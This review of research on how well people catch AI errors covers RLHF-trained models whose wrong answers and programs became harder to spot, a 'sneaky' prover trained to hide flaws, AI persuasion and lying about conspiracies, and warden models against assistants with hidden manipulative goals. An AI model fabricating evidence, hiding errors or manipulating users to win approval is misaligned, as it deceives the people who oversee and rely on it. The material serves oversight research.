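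Contradictions also help people notice other errors. When Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched people answer factual questions with ChatGPT, participants treated inconsistencies in its explanations as a sign that it was unreliable. They also looked for sources to verify details and relied less on wrong answers when the sources were helpful. If later models explain their wrong answers more consistently, people will lose the cue that inconsistencies provide, even when the underlying mistake is the same. The detection rate would then fall within a single kind of error, so the decline would remain after correcting for the mix of error types.

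A researcher who finds a downward trend therefore needs to sort the errors into kinds before looking at how many of them people caught. If "hard" means "often missed", any decline will look like a shift toward harder errors. The researcher also needs the false alarm rate, to tell whether people have become worse at distinguishing errors from correct work or less willing to object.

Detection rates are harder to measure for better models because they make fewer errors. Estimating a detection rate of about 32% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 85 errors if each judgement is independent. Collecting that many takes about 850 outputs from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and 8,500 from one that is wrong 1% of the time. Estimating a separate rate for each kind of error multiplies these numbers. Small studies of very accurate models will therefore produce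 noisy trends, whether or not people are getting worse at catching errors.

### People who did better with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues found that people could add a good deal to a model that already matched or beat them. Their sandwiching experiment used four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, and QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to answer.

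The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied ten participants, five for each task. They could talk to a dialogue assistant with 52 billion parameters however they liked, and could restart the conversation. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

On the exam questions, people alone and the assistant asked directly each scored 57%, while people working with the assistant scored 75%. On the stories, people scored 49% alone, the assistant 59% and the pair 77%. The researchers then had the assistant reason step by step 20 times and kept the version its reward model rated highest. This raised the assistant's scores to 66% on the exam questions and 67% on the stories, still about ten points below people working with it. When the researchers combined the four participants' answers, weighted by confidence, the assisted groups reached 78% on the exam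 questions and 86% on the stories.

These figures measure correct answers rather than how often people caught errors, but they imply a rough minimum for that rate. The assistant got 43 of every 100 exam questions wrong when asked directly. Even if people kept all 57 of its correct answers, they must have answered at least 18 of the other 43 questions correctly (about 42%) to score 75%. Using the assistant's best score instead, the minimum is about 28%. The comparison is approximate because the assistant answered a larger set of questions than the participants did.

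Participants described how they checked the assistant's answers. On the exam questions, they came to trust its facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation each time, to see whether the assistant was consistent. On the stories, they asked for a quotation that supported the answer and then searched the text for it.

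Several features of the experiment inflated the result or made it less like real oversight. One participant in each group of five, working alone, outscored the model and did far better than the others, with 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues excluded both because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but acknowledged that this made it harder to see cases where the assistant did not help. Participants were also shown the right answer after every question, which real overseers would not be. This seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of their work.

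The assistant also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the combined vote gave the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time, so an overseer who accepted those answers without further checks would have been wrong on almost one in five.

### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

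Recchia and colleagues doubted that cross-examination explained the gain on exam questions. They found that participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a replication by the original researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both sets of data, people who sent more than one message were less likely to answer correctly, whereas one might expect the opposite if questioning the assistant exposed its errors.

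They suggest a simpler strategy, in which people answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept what the assistant says. With this strategy, a person and an assistant can do better together than either would alone, without anyone spotting a flaw in an argument.

The message counts are weak evidence on their own, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes under either explanation. But the strategy also makes a prediction that the published scores can test. Suppose a person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. An unaided score of 57% then implies that *k* is about 43%. If the person instead accepts the assistant's answer whenever they do not know, and the assistant is right a share *m* of the time, the pair scores

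*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

With *m* at 57%, this comes to about 76%, and the participants scored 75%. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the assistant is no better on questions people know than on those they don't, and that people can tell which questions they know. Still, the calculation shows that the strategy is enough to produce a gain as large as Bowman and colleagues found.

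By the same calculation, the pair's advantage over the assistant would shrink as the assistant improves. The advantage is *k*(1 − *m*), since people's knowledge helps only where the assistant would have been wrong. Even if people know as much as before, it falls from 18 points when the assistant is right 57% of the time to about four points at 90% and less than half a point at 99%. In practice it would probably shrink faster, because a model that has learned almost everything is likely to have learned what its overseers know.

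On the stories, the strategy predicts 72% accuracy, and people scored 77%. Recchia and colleagues found no relation between message counts and accuracy there either, and accept that their explanation does not account for that half of the result. The participants' notes suggest another explanation, which is that they had the text in front of them and could look for any quotation the assistant produced. People can check answers this way without knowing more than the model, as long as they have something reliable to check against.

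### When people start out knowing little

In the first of their own two experiments, Recchia and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. They gave each of the 192 participants four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language that hardly anyone speaks. The model had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants estimated which option was right, questioned the model and then gave a final estimate. The instructions included techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as resetting the conversation to cross-examine the model.

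The paper is inconsistent about which model the first experiment used. The introduction to the experiment lists a June 2023 version of GPT-4. But according to the method description, participants talked to GPT-3.5, an older model, and the appendix also lists GPT-3.5 as the model used to select the questions and write the arguments that some participants saw. The appendix is more detailed, so the results are best read as applying to GPT-3.5. The second experiment used GPT-4 throughout.

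Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, and the difference was statistically significant. The table compares these results with Bowman and colleagues' and with the score a person would get by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest.

| Questions | People alone | Model alone | Know-or-defer prediction | People with model |
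|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57% | 57% | 76% | 75% |
| Timed story questions (QuALITY) | 49% | 59% | 72% | 77% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban | 55% | 75% | 78% | 71% |

With only two options, 55% is barely better than guessing and implies that people knew about one answer in ten and guessed the rest. They had little to add, and they scored lower than the simple strategy would have because they overruled the model on the wrong questions. The comparison across rows is consistent with people adding less once a model is well ahead of them, but it can't establish this because the two experiments also differed in their participants, the kind of question, the time people spent and whether they learned the answers as they went.

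In this experiment, the model was wrong on one question per participant, 192 in all. Participants ended up right on 72 of those, a detection rate of 37.5%. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. Together, these rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.6, roughly half that of the overseer in the earlier worked example.

Even this overstates how well questioning exposed errors. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations, and in 20 of them the model had supported the right answer this time, presumably by chance or because of how the participant had phrased the question. Four participants seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one had broken the rules by looking up the answer, one already knew it, and six had learned nothing useful from the conversation. In the remaining 40 conversations, about a fifth of the model's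 errors, people drew out a contradiction or pieced together the right answer from what the model told them.

Recchia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's approach to questioning the model on 72 new problems, to see whether this improved on the 75% it scored unaided. It did best, at 84.9%, when imitating a participant whose conversations were unusually long. The researchers thought the long conversations helped by giving the model more steps in which to reconsider its answer, much as prompting it to reason step by step would. Human questioners can add less to a model that already reasons this way unprompted.

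Half of the participants had also read two arguments from the model before talking to it, one for each option. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. But on questions the model had got wrong, people who had seen both arguments were clearly more accurate, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching drop in accuracy on questions it had got right.

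This result was exploratory and rests on about 96 wrong answers in each group. It is also unclear how people used the arguments. Those who saw both moved less towards the model's answer in general, so the arguments may have made them more willing to disagree as well as better at seeing when they should. Their stated probabilities were less accurate overall than the other group's, partly because the other group trusted a model that was usually right. Still, the gain was on errors that people would otherwise accept, which is where oversight most needs it.

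### Research that made people more certain of wrong answers

People may have done poorly because they lacked time and something to check the answers against. Participants in the second experiment had both. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They could not use AI systems for the research. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

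In one question, participants chose which of two Lojban sentences better translated a remark about crying at a funeral. The sentences differed by a single word, which anyone could look up in an online dictionary. Half of the participants also received six research questions suggested by GPT-4, such as what each of the two words meant, with its note on how important each question was.

The suggestions did not help. People who received them answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for people without them. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with suggestions did slightly worse. The difference vanished in the second wave of 39, but by then the researchers had added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and changed the instructions, so the reason is unclear. The suggestions were also not very good, and experts who reviewed those for questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only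 about 40% were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

More worryingly, after 20 minutes of online research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than when they had just read it, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened in the second wave, when participants were paid for being right. Recchia and colleagues think participants became more confident each time they found support for any of the model's claims, whether or not that claim settled the question. An argument for a wrong answer may contain many true statements, so someone who checks them one by one can end up more convinced of the conclusion.

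The research helped people somewhat, since they moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But they were still no more accurate than if they had accepted GPT-4's answer every time.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They scored 73% on average, the same as people with GPT-4's help. The group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so the average is uncertain. The spread of scores, with a standard deviation of 12 points, is more informative. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%.

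Among people who saw only GPT-4's answer and no suggestions, the standard deviation of scores was four percentage points. If each person had had an independent 74% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about six. The actual scores were closer together, as one would expect if most people were following the same answers. GPT-4's answers may have raised the scores of people who would have done badly alone, but they also seem to have kept the few who could have caught most of its mistakes from doing so.

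## Do more persuasive answers hide errors better?

In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, people who researched GPT-4's wrong answers became more confident in them, even though nobody had told GPT-4 to mislead them. Training on human approval might make this worse by rewarding a model for sounding right. To find out, we have to separate several effects that researchers all call persuasion.

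Persuasion experiments usually ask people their opinion on an issue, such as a government policy, before and after a conversation about it. Most of these issues have no verified answer, so researchers can't tell from a change of opinion whether anyone came to believe something false. To measure whether an answer hides its errors, they need questions with known answers. They can also use such questions to study whether a model's correct answers are easy to check. People who can't follow a correct solution may reject it or take it on trust. Those who take it on trust would probably also accept a wrong solution in the same style.

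Suppose people accept 60 of every 100 correct answers from a model and 30 of every 100 wrong ones. The model then adopts a more confident tone, and they accept 70 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones. The model is more persuasive and people catch fewer of its errors, but their sensitivity is still about 0.78, because they have only become more willing to accept any answer. If they had accepted 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, their sensitivity would have fallen to about 0.5, because only the wrong answers became more convincing. If they had accepted 70 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, it would have risen to about 1.4, because the answers became easier to check.

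### Training a model to win approval

In the RLHF experiment described earlier, Wen and colleagues trained two small models, each with seven billion parameters, on rewards that imitate human judgement. They used Llama 2 for questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder for programming problems.

For the passages, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

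The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people check code. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with the overseers' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as different overseers' verdicts correlated with one another.

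| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Detection rate, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 53.3% → 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 59.0% → 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% → 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the share of wrong outputs that overseers accepted rose by 23.5, 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, while the share of outputs that were correct barely changed. With the general reward model, that share fell from about 52% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing because the questions had two options.

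These figures also show that most or all of the extra approval went to wrong answers, which greater leniency alone would not explain. Every approved output is either correct or an escaped error, and every mistaken verdict is either an escaped error or a false alarm. So if the share of correct outputs stays the same, the rise in escaped errors is half the sum of the rises in approval and in mistaken verdicts. For the programs, that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the general reward model, about 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points of approval went to wrong answers. With the task-specific one, escaped errors rose by about 10.8 points, more than approval did, so overseers must also have approved fewer correct answers.

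The selection effect described earlier cannot explain the fall in detection, because Wen and colleagues calculated the detection rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question about a passage had only one wrong option, so on those questions the model defended the same wrong answer both times and only its argument changed. Each setting had about 100 questions that the model got wrong both times, so each rate has a margin of error of roughly ten points.

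The overseers spent at least as long checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes per passage with both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of them made more mistakes with the trained model. The programming result is the least certain, because it came from ten students and only just reached statistical significance.

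### How the wrong answers got past people

The overseers wrote down their reasons, which Wen and colleagues used to work out what had changed. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's were more plausible. For a question about funding open-access journals, the trained model produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and sums of money. One overseer agreed with the wrong answer because of these statistics.

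The trained model also chose real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer, so an overseer could look them up and find nothing wrong. Its faulty reasoning about cause and effect was harder to notice. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Training removed many contradictions of this kind, which had led participants in Kim and colleagues' study to see that ChatGPT was unreliable.

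In programming, wrong programs from the trained model often passed all of the three to five tests an overseer wrote, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the untrained model's program failed the overseer's own tests.

The trained model's programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into named parts, and more complicated control flow. As a result, overseers relied less on reading the code and more on running tests, which the programs often passed. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that overseers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

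The researchers then rewarded the model only for correct answers, instead of using an imitation of human judgement, and repeated the human tests on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than before, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the passages, the model's explanations had not improved along with its answers, and they left many overseers unsure.

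Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model. A detector that works on deception that was trained in deliberately may therefore miss errors that became convincing as a side effect of training.

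### Was the training realistic?

As noted above, Chandna and colleagues objected that the reward model never received the passage and the model in training received too little of it. They examined the code and found that the model in training received only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and it judged that about 88% did not. GPT-4o is a reasonable judge of this because it chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when it had the full text.

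In the critics' reproduction, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released already chose B for 88.5% of questions. A model that has to guess does no worse by always giving the same letter.

The critics then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and told the model to reason before answering. With the general reward model, the only setting they reran, accuracy rose to about 70% instead of staying near 50%. To see which change mattered, they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They concluded that the original effect was fragile. However, the original model fooled people more often even though its accuracy barely changed, so stable accuracy in the rerun does not show that people would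 have resisted the new model's arguments, which only another test with human overseers could establish.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed reward was part of the design. They wanted to simulate supervisors who lack the time to check a long text, and compared this to earlier debate experiments in which the judge could not read the story. They had not prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid them. Chandna and colleagues objected that judges in the earlier work had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper had not mentioned the missing text.

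The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. Hurried raters sometimes approve an argument without reading the source, but their haste does not stop the model from reading it. If a developer noticed that a model couldn't see the material for most of its questions, they would presumably fix that.

The critique is weaker for the programming task. The training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task.

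Whatever the flaws in the training, people accepted more wrong answers after the model had learned to score well on an imitation of their judgement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that outputs optimised to look right can fool people who have some relevant skill and a few minutes to check, but poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. That depends on how much information the reward model has and how easily the model can earn its reward by being correct.

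### Training solutions to be easy to check

If training can make errors harder to spot, it might also make them easier. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school-level mathematics problems. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to notice any mistake.

The researchers first trained a model only to reach the correct answer. It got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Paid contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

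This model's solutions became hard to check because its training didn't require them to be readable, not because it was rewarded for fooling anyone. Overseers could therefore lose the ability to catch errors even if a developer never trains on human approval.

The alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. The prover is randomly assigned either a helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or a sneaky role, in which it should get wrong solutions accepted. The researchers then train a new verifier on solutions that include the latest sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

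In the version that worked best, the reward depends on *v*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in the same batch:

- If *v* is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky), the reward is *v*.
- If *v* is positive and the solution does not suit the role, the reward is −*v*.
- If *v* is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

A helpful prover is penalized more for a wrong solution when that solution is more convincing. Ordinary RLHF would give a reward of *v* whether the solution was right or wrong, which is the incentive that pessimists worry about. The researchers can penalize convincing errors in the game only because they know the right answers.

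Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging its work. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. They suggest that developers might reduce it by letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn the result into a readable proof.

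The contractors got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but its later ones were mostly sound with one well-hidden flaw, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. The researchers warn that this part of the human testing came from a pilot with design flaws. If the result holds, the same procedure produces both a model whose work is easier to check and a model better at hiding errors. An overseer who doesn't know which role a model is playing benefits only if developers can make sure the model is playing the helpful one.

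The game also worked only when the verifier was the right size. Results were similar when the verifier had between about one thousandth and one sixtieth of the prover's computing power in training. With a verifier ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better settings might have made the game work in either case. If the lower limit is real, though, a small verifier may eventually be too weak to train a much more capable model to be clear. The researchers also used only one set of fairly easy problems, so we don't know whether clarity learned there would carry over to work without an answer key.

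### Explanations that are wrong but convincing

A language model's explanation can make a wrong answer harder to reject, even if the model has had no special training. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers fact-check claims with help from a language model or a search engine. The model gave a verdict on each claim and explained it, while the search engine returned passages to read. People relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong, and the researchers concluded that such explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages.

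When a model wrongly labels a claim as true, its explanation will usually support the claim too, so the explanation gives the overseer no independent evidence. A passage from another source can contradict the model. This fits with Bowman and colleagues' study, in which participants did well on questions about stories partly by searching the text for the assistant's quotations. The trained model in Wen and colleagues' experiment weakened even this check by choosing real quotations that supported wrong answers.

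### Changing opinions

The largest experiments on AI persuasion measure people's opinions, not whether they catch errors. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The researchers concluded that these methods were likely to affect persuasiveness more than making models larger or tailoring arguments to the individual. Where the methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

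This suggests that persuasiveness depends heavily on what developers train for and may not rise automatically as models grow. The methods worked by getting models to provide more information, and a model that makes more claims in order to persuade may be less careful about each one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders, including world debating champions and professional fundraisers, who had prepared and were competing for cash prizes. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The elite debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. When the researchers contacted participants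 again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and arrived in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

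Neither study measures how well people detect errors, because opinions about policy can't be marked right or wrong and participants were asked to discuss the issue, not to find false statements. The measured effect includes people persuaded by good evidence as well as people persuaded by made-up claims. The 2026 study comes closest, with a question about whether the conversation partner had lied or made things up. Participants' answers had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate. This suggests that people had little sense of how accurate their partner was overall, but it doesn't give a detection rate because they never had to judge individual claims.

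Even so, the number of claims could matter to overseers. At a minute per claim, checking a conversation with 37 claims would take 37 minutes, but a typical conversation lasts 14. An overseer who had only those 14 minutes would have to leave most of the claims unchecked. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, but limits on length might help people check a model's work as well as resist its arguments.

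Conspiracy theories allow a somewhat closer test, because their truth is less a matter of opinion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie. The AI could substantially raise or lower people's belief, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that argued against it.

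The damage was limited, because arguing against a theory produced more of the large changes in belief than arguing for it did, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguing for it. The experiment measured what people believed, not how well they checked claims. It also does not test Irving and colleagues' claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. That claim assumes that someone is there to refute the lie, and each participant heard only one side.

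### A second AI that warns the user

Another AI could follow the conversation and advise the user. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens*, a preregistered trial, meaning that they published their hypotheses and methods beforehand. Their warden is a language model that reads the exchange between a user and an AI assistant. After each of the assistant's messages, the warden either sends the user private advice or sends nothing. It can't block the assistant's messages or see the assistant's hidden reasoning.

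Each of the 120 participants made decisions in four situations: hiring one of two candidates, granting a coding assistant access to files, choosing a business strategy to present to a board, and picking an investment fund. In two of the four, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. Half of the conditions included a warden. The assistant was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

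Participants made the choice the adversarial assistant wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access, 38 for the board pitch and 19 for the hiring task, where it was not statistically significant. These rates measure decisions, not whether participants noticed the manipulation. Because every participant talked to an assistant, the rates also include people who would have made the same choice without one.

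The warden was weaker than the assistant it watched, which is encouraging for the idea that people could use trusted but less capable AI to oversee stronger AI. When the researchers replaced the users with language models, adversarial assistants succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with one no more capable than the simulated user and 10.8% with one as capable as the adversary. So most of the protection didn't require a warden as capable as the adversary. But individual simulated users predicted human decisions poorly, and telling them to be sceptical worked almost as well as some wardens. Wachowiak and colleagues also don't know whether the warden helped people through its specific advice or just by putting them on guard.

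Wardens also raised suspicions about honest assistants. When the assistant had no hidden goal, participants with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. The suspicion was not always harmful, since some participants who refused an honest request for access to a folder offered to upload the specific files instead.

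Whether the warden does more good than harm depends on how often assistants are adversarial. If a share *p* of them are, the warden prevents a bad decision in 35*p* of every 100 conversations and causes one in 8.6(1 − *p*). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it does more good than harm only when *p* is above about 20%. In the trial, half of the assistants were adversarial. The threshold for the simulations is about 40%. Both thresholds would be lower if a manipulated decision is worse than an overcautious one, and it may be far worse.

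## What happens to checking when errors become rare

The value of a human overseer depends on how often the AI goes wrong. In the main experiments so far, between a quarter and half of the AI's answers were wrong, but people who check a deployed system may see one error in a hundred outputs, or fewer. Psychologists studied this kind of work in radar operators, baggage screeners and radiologists long before language models existed.

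### People miss more of what they rarely see

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a later experiment with X-ray images of luggage, Wolfe's group found that the miss rate rose from 20% when half of the bags contained a target to 46% when 2% did.

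Other psychologists suspected that people were pressing the "nothing here" key out of habit, and found that people often caught their own mistakes if they could correct their last response. Habit explains some misses in easy searches. In the harder luggage task, people still missed more targets when targets were rare, even if they could correct their responses.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, keeping the share of clinic cases with cancer at about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in a single laboratory session. In the clinic, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers and flagged 20% of the healthy cases. In the laboratory, they missed 12% and flagged 27%. All six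 laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

When targets are rare, people could become worse at telling them from other things, or only less willing to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people less willing to report a target, shifting their threshold by about 1.8 standard deviations. The change in sensitivity, their ability to tell targets from other things, averaged 0.13 and was not statistically significant. Small studies tended to report larger threshold shifts, so 1.8 may be too high. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

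The mammogram results fit this pattern less well. By the formula given earlier, the radiologists' criterion rose from −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic, but their sensitivity also fell, from about 1.79 to 1.37. The study included only 50 cancers and the two settings differed in other ways, so the loss of sensitivity is uncertain.

When errors are rare, people may also stop looking sooner. *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) distinguishes how much evidence someone needs before reporting a target from when they give up searching. When they give up matters for long outputs, because an overseer who stops reading a program early won't see a faulty line further down, even if they would readily have reported it.

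Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further toward reporting nothing when they learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes do the opposite, and when clear cases become scarce they start counting milder ones. An overseer who never learns whether their judgments were right might therefore start rejecting good work for trivial faults.

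### Long watches and trusted machines

Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who studied why wartime radar operators missed signals, published the classic experiment on sustained attention in 1948. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and responded to occasional jumps of twice the usual length. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

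Later researchers attributed much of this decline to a growing reluctance to respond. But Raja Parasuraman showed in 1979 that people also become less able to tell signals from non-signals when events come quickly and they must compare each one with something held in memory. Someone following an AI's rapid sequence of actions works under much the same conditions.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If they are right, changing the threshold for reporting a target will prevent only some of the misses, because someone whose mind is wandering takes in little evidence to judge.

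Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to stop looking for evidence against it. In an experiment published by Parasuraman and colleagues in 1993, people did two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that experts were as vulnerable as novices and that practice and instructions did not solve the problem.

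*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. These figures do not show whether the physicians had a higher threshold for disagreeing, because they treated the advice as strong evidence, or a lower sensitivity to errors, because they had stopped examining the image.

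### When most objections are false alarms

The radiologists in the clinic caught 70% of cancers and flagged 20% of healthy cases. Consider an overseer with the same rates, checking a model that is right 99% of the time. Of 10,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and the overseer catches 70. The other 9,900 are correct and the overseer rejects 1,980. Only 70 of the 2,050 objections are right, or about 3.4%. In general, the share of objections that are right is

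(1 − *a*)*d* / [(1 − *a*)*d* + *af*]

An overseer who objects and is wrong 28 times for every time they are right has good reason to object less, even if the remaining errors are no harder to see than before. How much less depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose an escaped error costs *K* times as much as a needless objection. Objecting pays when the odds that the output is wrong are better than 1 to *K*. In the bell-curve model used earlier, an impression of strength *x* is exp(*d*′*x* − *d*′²/2) times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. Multiplying that by the odds of an error before checking, (1 − *a*)/*a*, gives the odds after checking, so the best threshold is

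*t* = *d*′/2 + ln[*a* / ((1 − *a*)*K*)] / *d*′

The table applies this to an overseer with a sensitivity of 1.37. The second and third columns assume the overseer keeps catching 70% of errors and rejecting 20% of correct outputs. The last column gives the detection rate at the best threshold if missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct output (*K* = 1).

| Model accuracy | Objections that are right | Needless objections per error caught | Best *d* if both mistakes cost the same |
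|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 0.7 | 53% |
| 90% | 28% | 2.6 | 18% |
| 99% | 3.4% | 28 | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.35% | 285 | almost 0 |

When an AI is right 99% of the time, an overseer judged by overall accuracy does best by accepting practically everything. That policy scores 99%, while an overseer who catches 70% of errors scores about 80% because of needless objections. The second overseer's threshold for objecting would be best only if a missed error were about 80 times as bad as a needless objection.

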